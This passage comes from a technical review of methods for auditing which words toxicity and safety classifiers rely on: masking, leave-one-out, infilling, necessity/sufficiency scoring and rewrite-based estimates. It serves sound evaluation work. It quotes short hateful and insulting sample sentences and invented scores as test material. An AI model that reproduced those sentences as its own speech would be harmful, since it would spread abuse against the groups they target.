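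*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found the same problem and a similar solution. When every word is masked, a model can do no better than always giving the most common label. Models with ordinary training did worse than that, so the masks were causing wrong answers. Models also trained on masked texts did not have this problem, and they still performed as well on full texts.

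The new training also lowered comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Hase and colleagues tried many random word sets for each text and kept the best. Comprehensiveness was 55.78 points for the ordinary models and 31.62 for the retrained ones. They explain that it is easier to find words whose removal sends a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the remaining text is unlike the model's training data. If so, a large part of the original score came from the unfamiliarity of the remaining text.

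Hase and colleagues' account fits the SNLI results better than another possible explanation for the drop. The new training rewards a model for giving the same answer when most of the text is missing, which should lower comprehensiveness by itself. But it should also improve sufficiency, which got worse by 16.92 points on SNLI. The retrained models, unlike the ordinary ones, were not fully confident when they had only a few well-chosen words.

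The remedy has a drawback that follows from their own reply to Sara Hooker's objection. A model trained on texts with gaps is a different model, so its scores can't show for certain how the classifier it replaces behaves. An operator who wants explanations of this kind has to deploy the retrained model.

Training on masked copies also changes what a masked word means. For example, the training data might include "You are an idiot", labeled toxic, and a copy that reads "You are an" followed by a mask token, also labeled toxic. The model then learns to estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic when one word is unknown. Hase and colleagues consider this the right behavior for a model with incomplete evidence. A leave-one-out score from such a model measures what the word adds to the evidence in the other words, as the conditional scores of the previous section do. It does not show how the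 classifier would treat a comment written without the insult.

### Masking word by word in toxicity classifiers

Hase and colleagues used no toxicity datasets, but Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two, Wikipedia Toxic Comments and Civil Comments (reader comments from news sites), as well as on film reviews and tweets about climate change. They ranked the tokens in each text with Integrated Gradients, which estimates each token's influence from the model's internal gradients. They then replaced tokens with the symbol for an unknown word, one at a time from the highest-ranked down, until the classifier's prediction changed. Their *fidelity* score is 1 minus the average share of tokens they had to mask, so it is high when masking a few top-ranked tokens is enough to change the prediction. Other researchers had treated a higher score as a sign that a model is easier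 to interpret.

| Dataset | Model | F1 | Fidelity | Verdict never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9% of texts |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94% |

BERT and RoBERTa classify the Wikipedia comments about equally well, but BERT's fidelity score is more than twice RoBERTa's. Crothers and colleagues point out that 90.84% of these comments are not toxic. Hiding words in a non-toxic comment should not make it toxic, so a model that correctly continues to classify it as non-toxic gets a low fidelity score.

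BERT's label changed on 91% of the texts, so it must have labeled most of the harmless comments toxic at some point as more tokens were replaced with unknown-word symbols. Texts whose label never changed count as 100% masked, so we can calculate the average for the others. Their labels changed after about 67% of the tokens were masked for BERT and about 16% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's few changes may well reflect real reliance on a handful of words, but BERT's mostly happened when about two-thirds of the text was symbols.

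Masking or deleting words can change a classifier's output erratically. In a test by Crothers and colleagues, BERT rated the film review "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% likely to be positive. The score fell to 71.7% when they masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", then rose to 94.8% as they masked more words. When they instead deleted words until only "words" remained, the score was 94.6%. An auditor who compared only the first and last steps would conclude that the adjectives hardly mattered.

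To check whether masked texts are unfamiliar to the models, Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of full and masked texts. In every case, masking moved the texts away from the center of the original data. Film reviews averaged 12 tokens, and masking two moved a review well outside the region of the unmasked reviews. Masking two tokens made little difference in Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97. Leave-one-out is therefore much safer on a long comment than on a short insult. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the shift in representations on the models' verdicts, so the link between the two is an inference.

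Training can also change the fidelity score a lot. Crothers and colleagues retrained the classifiers on texts altered by four automatic attacks. BERT's fidelity on ordinary Civil Comments texts rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack, while other models showed no consistent pattern. The researchers advise against using such scores to compare models and suggest the plainer name "sensitivity to iterative masking". In an audit, masking can therefore help rank words by their effect on one classifier, but it is poor evidence that one classifier relies on single words more than another.

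### Newer models without a mask token

These results date from 2021 and 2023 and apply to BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in masked words during pretraining. Most current guard models are decoder-only language models, which learn to predict the next token and usually have no mask token.

Researchers still disagree about how to remove words from a model's input. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with whitespace, in tests that include a hate speech dataset. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to them, because deletion would shift the positions of the remaining tokens. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) masks one token at a time to find the words that make a reasoning model refuse a request, then uses the results in safety training. Masking two or three neighboring tokens at once lowered the final model's safety score from 85.86 to 79.65 and 77.77, respectively, and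 raised its rate of needless refusals from 28% to about 33%. Longer gaps make the text less natural and also make it harder to tell which token mattered, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a proposed fix that keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of removing a fixed set of words. They found that this favors methods that give high scores overall. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's 0.2, the sufficiency test keeps four times as many words for the first method, which will look better for that reason alone. They corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and then no method was consistently best on sufficiency. However, the test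 still replaces each dropped word with a zero vector, which was among the worst replacement rules in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

Qin, Wang and colleagues are more confident about masking. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), they mask every combination of words in a question to measure how small changes in a prompt's format affect 50 language models. They write that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

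The evidence does not support this even for models that have a real mask token. Masking was one of the better rules for BERT, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* showed that a classifier still handled masks badly if it had never seen them while learning its task. The case is weaker for the models that Qin and colleagues tested, because their "mask" is a substitute. For Llama 2 and Mistral, it is the symbol for an unknown word. For many Qwen models, it is a padding token that also marks the end of a text, so a masked question appears to contain the end of a document mid-sentence. Qin and colleagues also use every combination of words, so at least half of the inputs are missing half or more of their words.

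Their comparisons of two prompt formats on one model may still hold, because the same masks appear in both formats and part of the distortion should cancel out. Their ranking of all 50 models is less reliable, since different models received different substitutes, and Crothers and colleagues found misleading differences even between two models that received the same substitute. An auditor who masks words in the input of a guard built on Llama or Qwen faces the same difficulty.

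### A guard model trained on masked text

One recent guard model avoids the problem by design. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens in any order. To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides some of its tokens and estimates how probable they are if the prompt is "unsafe" and how probable they are if it is "safe". The safety score is

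s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and the verdict is "unsafe" when s is positive. By default, the model averages over three random masks for each label, each hiding 15% of the tokens. To measure the influence of token i, Lek and colleagues mask it, recompute the score, and take the difference

Δᵢ = s − s(with token i masked)

A positive Δᵢ means that the token made the text look more unsafe to the model. Hase and colleagues' objection largely does not apply here, because the model was trained on masked text in both its original training and its safety training, and so learned from data what to output for a masked prompt. As with their retrained classifiers, though, a mask represents an unknown word rather than the absence of a word.

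To test the scores, Lek and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in unsafe prompts, had LLaDA-Guard fill the gaps as if the prompts were safe, and used Qwen3Guard to check whether the results were safe. They repeated this with progressively higher limits on how many tokens could change. For comparison, they also ranked tokens by attention, the internal weight a model gives each token when producing its verdict, in LLaDA-Guard and 12 other guards.

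At the smallest budget, leave-one-out made 37.6% of the prompts safe, compared with 21.3% for attention in LLaDA-Guard and 19.6% for the best of the other guards. The gap was smaller at the largest budget, where Lek and colleagues report an average of 60.7% for leave-one-out and 53.0% for attention, but their results for the three datasets (99.0%, 55.0% and 17.0%) average 57.0%.

The comparison within LLaDA-Guard is good evidence that leave-one-out finds better tokens than attention. The comparison doesn't show how much the training on masked text contributed, because no guard without that training used leave-one-out. The test also favors methods that find words Qwen3Guard treats as harmful, which may not be the words that drive LLaDA-Guard's verdict. If LLaDA-Guard relied on a shortcut, a score that correctly identified the shortcut would do badly on this test.

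The filled-in prompts can also differ greatly from the original. In one example, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became a request for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe". The new prompt is safe because it asks for something else, so the classifier's verdict on it doesn't show the effect of any one word.

### Comparing a ranking with random words

Removing almost any words can disturb a classifier, so testing a word ranking requires a control edit, such as removing the same number of random words. Random choices can be hard to beat. Hase and colleagues let LIME and a random search run the model the same number of times, normally 1,000. The random search, which tried random sets of words and kept the best, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

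*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) used controls of this kind on two diffusion language models. It ranked the tokens in the models' written reasoning in two ways and reset the top-ranked ones to see whether the answers improved. Resetting the tokens chosen by leave-one-out ranking gave accuracy 16.8 points higher in one version of the test, and 18.2 points higher in another, than resetting the same number of random tokens. Resetting the tokens that the answer affected most strongly did no better than resetting random ones. The comparison with random tokens made it possible to tell which ranking was useful, but the test covered only 50 items.

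Studies of toxicity classifiers often skip this step. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 Civil Comments texts and examined its decisions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Its accuracy on 4,000 test comments was 94%, although a classifier that flagged nothing would have reached 92%. It wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 toxic ones.

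In the false positives examined, SHAP often gave most of the weight to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. The toxic comments that the classifier missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical, and Integrated Gradients gave weak, spread-out weights to their words. This suggests that the classifier flags comments for individual words and misses hostility that uses none of them, which is consistent with other researchers' findings on toxicity models.

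Dhara and Sheth chose to discuss selected examples rather than run an automated check, so the pattern is still a hypothesis. SHAP also computes its scores by removing words, so a single word's high score could partly reflect how the classifier reacts to missing text. The check would take little work with only 118 false positives. An auditor could remove the word that SHAP ranks highest from one copy of each comment, remove a random word of the same type from another copy, and compare how many verdicts change.

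## Experiments that put plausible words in place of the originals

Deleting or masking words produces text that people do not post. Infilling avoids this by having a language model write new words that fit the rest of the comment. But the new words have meanings too, so an infill can make the comment more or less harmful in addition to removing the word under study.

### Averaging over the words a language model proposes

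Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed averaging over many possible replacements. They hide one token, use BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap, and run the classifier on each version. The average output, weighted by those likelihoods, stands for the classifier's output when the token is unknown:

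p(y | x without xᵢ) = Σ p(w | rest of x) × p(y | x with w in place of xᵢ)

The sum runs over all words w. It calculates the theory section's "draw given the rest" directly instead of estimating it from random draws.

Suppose a classifier gives "You are an idiot" a toxicity score of 0.95, and BERT proposes only three words for the last position (the figures are invented):

| Proposed word | Probability in the gap | Toxicity score | Product |
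|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| adult | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| idiot | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 |

The products add up to 0.245, so the classifier's reliance on "idiot" is 0.95 − 0.245 = 0.705. Kim and colleagues instead report the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log₂[p/(1 − p)]. On that scale, the reliance is 4.25 − (−1.62) = 5.87. Because BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, Kim and colleagues skip words with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the likelihoods of the rest.

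The opening example is the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated 97.9% likely to be positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered this to 89.0%, as if the comma mattered. Replacing it with "not" lowered it to 45.7%, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the weighted average. The comma's score ends up close to zero, as it should.

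They also used film reviews in which people had labeled each word as positive, negative or neutral. Across 500 reviews, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 when a zero vector replaced them. This is decent evidence that marginalization gives lower scores to words that don't matter, though a method could also get this result by giving low scores to nearly every word.

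### When the language model guesses the original word

Suppose a classifier gives "Go back to your own country" a toxicity score of 0.90. BERT might assign a probability of 0.90 to "country", 0.06 to "home" and 0.04 to "room", and the classifier might score the sentence 0.30 with "home" and 0.10 with "room". The average score, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.832, so the measured reliance on "country" is only 0.068. But if "country" is excluded from the average, the score falls to 0.22, a drop of 0.68.

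The reason is visible once the original word has its own term. If the language model gives it a probability of p, then

reliance = (1 − p) × [f(x) − average output over the other words]

A word that the language model can easily predict therefore gets a low score, however much the classifier depends on it. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT's first choice was the original word for 49% of tokens in film reviews, 59% in the SNLI sentence pairs and 65% in a set of much longer reading passages. In these cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. At a probability of 0.81, the formula limits the word's score to at most 0.19.

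The cap applies to differences in probability. But log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1, so a drop from 0.999 to 0.81 still counts as almost 8 on Kim and colleagues' scale. The problem remains when the classifier is less certain or a word is almost fully predictable. Pham and colleagues give the example of "hot air balloons", where any two of the words make the third nearly certain. The scores of all three words stayed near zero each of the three times the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Insults and threats often come in stock phrases, so this problem would come up regularly in an audit of a safety classifier.

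Pham and colleagues also explain why marginalization had looked better than deletion-style baselines. Kim and colleagues had tested each ranking by replacing the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, which is close to how their own method produces its scores. When Pham and colleagues simply deleted the top-ranked words, marginalization came last of four methods and leave-one-out deletion came first. To avoid this problem, they then used Sara Hooker and colleagues' test, which trains new classifiers without the top-ranked words. Marginalization and leave-one-out deletion differed significantly in one of six comparisons, where deletion did better.

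A simple fix is to leave the original word out of the average. Pham and colleagues object that if "country" has nearly all the probability, hardly anyone would write the remaining words there. How much this matters depends on the sentence. "Go back to your own room" is an unlikely thing to say to a stranger, but it is good English, and a toxicity scorer should be able to score it.

### Scoring necessity and sufficiency word by word

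Balkır and colleagues also tried using BERT to fill the gaps, but it put most of the probability on one or a few very common words. They switched to a version of the language model GPT-2 that can fill a gap with one to seven tokens. They also split reliance into the two scores that the opening section illustrated with "I hate women".

Let a be the word under study and a′ an alternative, and let y be the verdict "hateful" and y′ the verdict "not hateful". For texts c that resemble the original comment,

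Necessity = P( f(c with a′ in place of a) = y′ | c contains a and f(c) = y )

Sufficiency = P( f(c with a in place of a′) = y | c contains a′ and f(c) = y′ )

A word's necessity is the chance that removing it from a flagged text clears the text, and its sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a harmless text gets the text flagged.

Estimating necessity and sufficiency separately for every word would take too many runs, so Balkır and colleagues use each edited text for several words. They hide a random subset of the words, merge neighboring gaps into one, let GPT-2 fill the gaps and record the classifier's prediction. Each edited text counts toward the necessity of every word that was replaced and the sufficiency of every word that was kept. If an edit replaces k of the n words, its weight is proportional to 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency, because credit for the outcome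 is divided among the replaced words or the kept words, respectively. In practice, they also drop the conditions on f(c) to save computation.

The table works through the word "women" in "I hate women", with invented infills and verdicts:

| Words replaced | Result | Flagged? | Counts toward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | "I hate surprises" | Yes | Necessity | 1 |
| I, women | "We hate mornings" | Yes | Necessity | 1/2 |
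| hate, women | "I like coffee" | No | Necessity | 1/2 |
| all three | "See you tomorrow" | No | Necessity | 1/3 |
| I | "They hate women" | Yes | Sufficiency | 1/2 |
| hate | "I admire women" | No | Sufficiency | 1/2 |
| I, hate | "Meet the women" | No | Sufficiency | 1 |

Replacing "women" stopped the classifier from flagging the text in two of four cases, with a combined weight of 0.83 out of 2.33, so the necessity is 0.36. When "women" was kept, the classifier still flagged the text in one of three cases, with a weight of 0.5 out of 2, so the sufficiency is 0.25. This classifier reacts mainly to the word "hate", whatever its target.

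Balkır and colleagues trained the infiller only on 130,430 tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments and news site comments that annotators had labeled neutral. An infiller also trained on abusive text would have learned that identity terms often appear in abuse. When filling in text around the word "Muslims", it might produce a hateful sentence, which a good classifier would correctly flag. The word would then look sufficient to trigger a flag because of the text the infiller added. With neutral infills, a flag is much more likely to be due to the word that stayed.

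### Six classifiers on HateCheck sentences

Balkır and colleagues took 120 explicitly hateful sentences about women or Muslims from HateCheck, a test suite that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. HateCheck fills hand-written templates with the names of groups, and each template tests one ability, such as recognizing that "I love [group]" is not hateful. Balkır and colleagues generated roughly 100 edits per word for each of the two scores, 66,120 edited texts in all. They ran the same edits through six BERT classifiers, two trained on each of three datasets collected by teams led by Founta, Davidson and Vidgen. In each pair, one classifier was trained to flag hate speech and the other to flag abuse of any kind.

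They then compared the scores with how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences that named the same group:

| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | False positives, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | SHAP, "Muslims" | False positives, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
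| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The classifier trained on Founta's hate labels flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and 2% of those about women. Its sufficiency scores, which came from hateful sentences only, were also higher for Muslims (0.81) than for women (0.29).

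SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the first flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the second 22%. The word's sufficiency was higher than its necessity in the first classifier (0.82 and 0.65) and lower in the second (0.41 and 0.83), a difference that a single score can't show. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" a score of about zero in Davidson's hate classifier, which flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

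That pair of classifiers is the worst case for SHAP, though. Over all twelve combinations of classifier and group, the false positive rate has a correlation of 0.95 with sufficiency and 0.76 with SHAP. Sufficiency also has a built-in advantage, because it measures how often the classifier flags mostly neutral text containing the word, which is nearly what the false positive test measures. The high correlation confirms that the infiller produces usable neutral text. An auditor who already has a set of harmless sentences about a group can run the classifier on them directly and learn the same thing.

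Necessity provides different information, but the evidence for it is weaker. Balkır and colleagues expected a classifier with low necessity for identity terms to flag hostile text whatever its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups and flagged 37% of hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged none. The relationship is loose for classifiers between these two. The Davidson and Vidgen abuse classifiers had almost identical necessity scores (0.82 or 0.83 for both groups), but the first flagged 28% of abuse aimed at individuals and the second 61%. Some of those flags are correct, since "I will hurt you" is abuse under most policies.

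Auditors should also compare an identity term's necessity score with the scores of filler words in the same sentence, which serve the same purpose as a control edit. For the sentence "These women disgust me so much", the Founta hate classifier had a necessity of 0.99 for "women", 0.81 for "These" and about 0.5 for "so" and "much". Many of the edits that replaced "much" also replaced other words, with text that was harmless by design, so the verdict often changed for reasons unrelated to "much". When the sentence named Muslims instead of women, "much" scored 0.01.

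These results come from two groups, six classifiers trained once each, and short English sentences made from templates. Each false positive rate is calculated from 45 sentences, so 78% is 35 sentences and 2% is one. Some infills, such as "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying", went usefully beyond HateCheck's categories, but Balkır and colleagues note that quality tended to fall as the number of gaps rose. This affects sufficiency most, because the weight 1/(n − k) is largest when the infiller has rewritten everything except the word under study.

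### Whether infills are strange or carry new evidence

These experiments seem to conflict with Hase and colleagues' comparison of replacement rules, in which filling in plausible words often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best rule did. If lower accuracy means that a text is stranger to a classifier, then text filled in with plausible words would be stranger than text full of mask symbols, which is hard to believe.

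Some of the conflict disappears once the number of replaced words is taken into account. Pham and colleagues replaced or deleted one token at a time and measured the loss of accuracy:

| Edit | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token replaced with BERT's suggestions | 2.20 points | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

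Infilling a single word did slightly less damage than deleting it, and neither did much. Hase and colleagues, however, removed 20% to 80% of the tokens. Kim and colleagues had already warned that BERT's suggestions get worse when many words are missing, and they stopped their own tests at 20%.

The comparison was also uneven. Hase and colleagues used the majority verdict from ten randomly masked copies of each text for the other four rules, but only one copy for marginalization because it was so slow. If each copy had a 70% chance of getting the right verdict, independently of the others, a majority of ten would be right about 90% of the time. Real copies overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but voting could explain some of the 10 points.

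The remaining effect probably has more to do with changes in meaning than with strange text. If BERT fills the gaps in "a ___ film with ___ acting", it may well produce "great" and "good", even if the reviewer wrote "dull" and "wooden". A classifier that labels the new review positive is correct, but the experiment counts this as an error because it uses the old label. Separating the two explanations would require relabeling the infilled texts and checking the classifier against the new labels, which neither team did.

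Balkır and colleagues provide indirect evidence by repeating their experiment with mask symbols in place of the infills, keeping the number and position of the changes the same. Necessity fell in all twelve combinations of classifier and group, for example from 0.82 to 0.53 for "women" in the Founta hate classifier. If the masks had mainly disrupted the classifiers, more verdicts should have changed, and necessity should have risen. A more plausible explanation is that an infill can supply evidence that the text is harmless, as in "I hate surprises", whereas "I hate" followed by a mask still looks like possible hate speech.

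All twelve sufficiency scores stayed within 0.01 of their earlier values. This agreement is surprising because one set of inputs consists of sentences and the other mostly of mask symbols. Balkır and colleagues don't explain it, and the comparison would be worth repeating before anyone relies on masks to save computation.

An infill score depends on what the infiller tends to write. Replacing "women" with neutral text measures how the classifier would treat a harmless version of the comment, while replacing it with whatever usually follows "I hate" measures how it would treat a typical one. Infilling helps most where deletion would distort the text most. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the many gaps that LIME creates, LIME's rankings improved in tests with retrained classifiers but did not match the words people had highlighted as important any more closely.

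### Searching a whole dataset for influential words

The methods so far explain one comment at a time. A developer looking for faults may want to know which of the thousands of words in a whole dataset can change a classifier's verdict, but testing every word in every sentence is slow. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing which words to test as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. A bandit algorithm spends most of its trials on the options that have given the best results so far, but occasionally tries others.

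In SMAB the options are words, and each word comes with the sentences that contain it. At each step the algorithm

1. picks a word, favoring those that have changed verdicts before;
2. has a masked language model replace it in its sentences, ten times over, and discards any replacement that equals the original;
3. runs the classifier and records how often the verdict changes in each sentence;
4. computes a local sensitivity L = 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂, where r₁ is the result for a random sentence and r₂ is the highest result for any sentence;
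5. updates the word's global sensitivity G to (N × G + L)/(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has picked the word before.

For example, if a word has G = 0.25 after four picks and the next L is 1, its G becomes (4 × 0.25 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Pandey and colleagues ran 200,000 steps. The method needs no correct labels or access to the classifier's internals. Discarding the original word also removes the cap that Pham and colleagues found in marginalization.

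However, Pandey and colleagues also set L to 1 whenever it is above zero. Since r₂ comes from the most affected sentence, a single changed verdict anywhere makes L equal 1, and a common word has many more chances to cause one than a rare word. Global sensitivity is therefore closer to a measure of whether a word can change a verdict somewhere than to a flip rate, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of texts would change.

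The main test ran a sentiment classifier on about 35,000 airline tweets generated from templates. Most of the global sensitivity scores were sensible, such as 0.04 for "Newark" and 0.76 for "creepy", but a random user name, "@MZ0ql9", got 0.93. The experiment doesn't show whether that score reflects a fault in the classifier or comes from the scoring method. Of 104 words that scored above 0.9, about 83 changed the classifier's verdict in at least one test sentence, which is an easy standard to meet.

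Pandey and colleagues also ran SMAB on hate speech data in nine languages, but to estimate accuracy, not to find shortcuts. The classifier tended to be less accurate in languages whose distribution of word sensitivities differed more from the English one (a correlation of −0.75 over eight languages). They didn't examine whether identity terms were among the sensitive words. With safety classifiers, SMAB looks most useful for choosing which words to test more closely.

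### Larger language models as infillers

Current language models write far better infills than GPT-2 and BERT, which were small. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a language model to swap the social groups named in posts. The model produced 15,175 edited posts when it could choose the new group freely, and 21,562 when it chose from a fixed list of group terms. The list makes the edits easier to compare because the auditor decides which groups appear.

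*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of finding a small edit that changes the output of a BERT classifier. Edits by large language models read naturally but often left the verdict unchanged, while older methods that use the classifier's internals to guide word substitutions usually changed it. This is a drawback for someone who wants an example of a changed verdict, but less of a problem for measuring reliance, because a plausible edit with no effect is also informative about what the classifier relies on.

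Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, combined infilling by a large model with LIME's linear fit. For each text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 versions, each with a different set of words replaced and the rest kept exactly as they were. In half of them, its instructions are to preserve the classifier's original label, and in the other half to push the text toward a different label. They tested this on a BERT classifier trained on HateXplain, a dataset in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. The measure was the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, for which random guessing gives 0.5:

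| Method | Score on 50 HateXplain posts |
|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.336 |
| LLiMe, which paraphrases the whole text | 0.480 |
| SHAP | 0.521 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.579 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.550 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.627 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.659 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low score to the nonsense left behind when it deletes a slur. But nonsense should push the score toward 0.5, not far below it, so something else may have been wrong with the LIME baseline. The choice of infiller also makes a large difference, since the scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the same classifier and the same 50 posts, differ by more than the scores for SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

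A more basic problem is that a word can get a high score because the language model treats it as hateful. When the aim is to change the label, LIME-LLM deliberately replaces words that already look important, and the language model fills the gaps with text it classes as harmless. The test compares the resulting scores with human judgments, so it favors scores that reflect the language model's view of what is hateful. As in the LLaDA-Guard test, an explanation that correctly identified a shortcut would have scored badly. The experiment also left out harmless posts and posts that the classifier got wrong, where shortcuts would show. It is good evidence that people find LIME-LLM's explanations reasonable, but weak evidence about what the classifier relied on.

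Another problem with using this approach on safety classifiers is that their inputs include text that a commercial language model may refuse to write. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, compared with none of the film reviews. Mihaila and colleagues suspect that safety filters caused the failures. If an infiller refuses the worst posts, the reliance scores will cover only the milder ones, so an auditor should report how many texts were excluded.

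*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examines which words in a prompt push eight chat models toward refusing, using a design that would also suit classifiers. A language model drafts a substitute for the most suspect word, and automatic checks reject the substitute if it contains another suspect word. A control edit replaces a word of similar frequency that seems to have no effect on refusal. For each of the 4,805 pairs of original and edited prompts, a separate model, GPT-6 Luna, judged whether the request stayed the same. This check catches substitutes that make a harmful request harmless, whose effect would otherwise look like reliance on the original word.

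## Experiments that rewrite a whole attribute of a text

Infilling can replace a word, but some features are spread over a whole text. Making a rude request polite or turning a command into a question requires changing several parts of the text at once. To measure a classifier's reliance on politeness, dialect, sentence form or length, auditors can ask a language model to rewrite a text with only that attribute changed, then compare the classifier's scores for the two versions. This is difficult because language models rarely change only the requested attribute.

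### What else changes in a rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, told GPT-4o to make texts longer, shorter, more positive or more negative "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o still removed web formatting codes from film reviews, corrected typos and gave casual posts a tidier, slightly formal style. When a text was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it until the researchers told it not to. Some texts didn't have the attribute at all, such as a neutral question about folding clothes. After GPT-4o made it positive and then negative, the question was about keeping the clothes "annoyingly the same size".

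A language model rewrites the whole text rather than editing it in place, so its spelling and punctuation habits can affect every sentence. It has also learned from text in which certain attributes usually occur together. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used fixed formulas to score texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and then sent language models 2,048 rewriting requests. When asked for text that was harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. They measured side effects on a scale where 0 means a text changed only as requested and 1 means none of the change was in the requested direction. The median was 0.718 even for the best model. Adding "don't change anything else" did not solve the problem, and picking the best of four attempts only lowered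 the median to 0.673. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to check.

*VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, splits the score difference between a text and its rewrite into four parts: the effect of the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes, and random noise in the scores. In a safety audit, a rewrite meant to make a threat more polite might accidentally change the quality being judged by also making the threat milder. Only the effect of the intended change measures reliance, and a single comparison can't separate it from the other three parts.

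### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. RATE has a language model rewrite a text to change an attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares these two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Both contain unintended changes from the rewriting, which should cancel out.

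Let f(y) be the score of text y, Re(y, 1) a rewrite that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If the original has the attribute, its estimated effect is

τ = f(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − f(Re(y, 0))

and if the original lacks it,

τ = f(Re(y, 1)) − f(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first formula over texts with the attribute estimates how much the attribute contributes in those texts. Averaging the second over texts without it estimates how much it would add to them. The two averages can differ a lot, so an auditor should report both, along with the overall average. Unlike the reliance formula in the theory section, these estimates keep their sign.

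The method needs two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, f = g(W, Z) + h(ξ), where W is the attribute, Z is everything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ is everything that it may change by accident, such as spelling. The other is that the rewriter draws ξ from the same distribution every time, whatever text it starts from and whichever way it is changing the attribute. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

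[g(1, Z) + E h(ξ)] − [g(0, Z) + E h(ξ)] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

which is the effect of the attribute alone. The side effects can be large, as long as they are equal on average.

Suppose that phrasing a prompt as a command instead of a question adds 0.05 to a classifier's harm score, and that every rewrite removes typos that add 0.10 (the figures are invented):

| Version | Form | Typos | Harm score |
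|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Command | Yes | 0.60 |
| Rewrite | Question | No | 0.45 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Command | No | 0.50 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.15, three times the true one. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.05.

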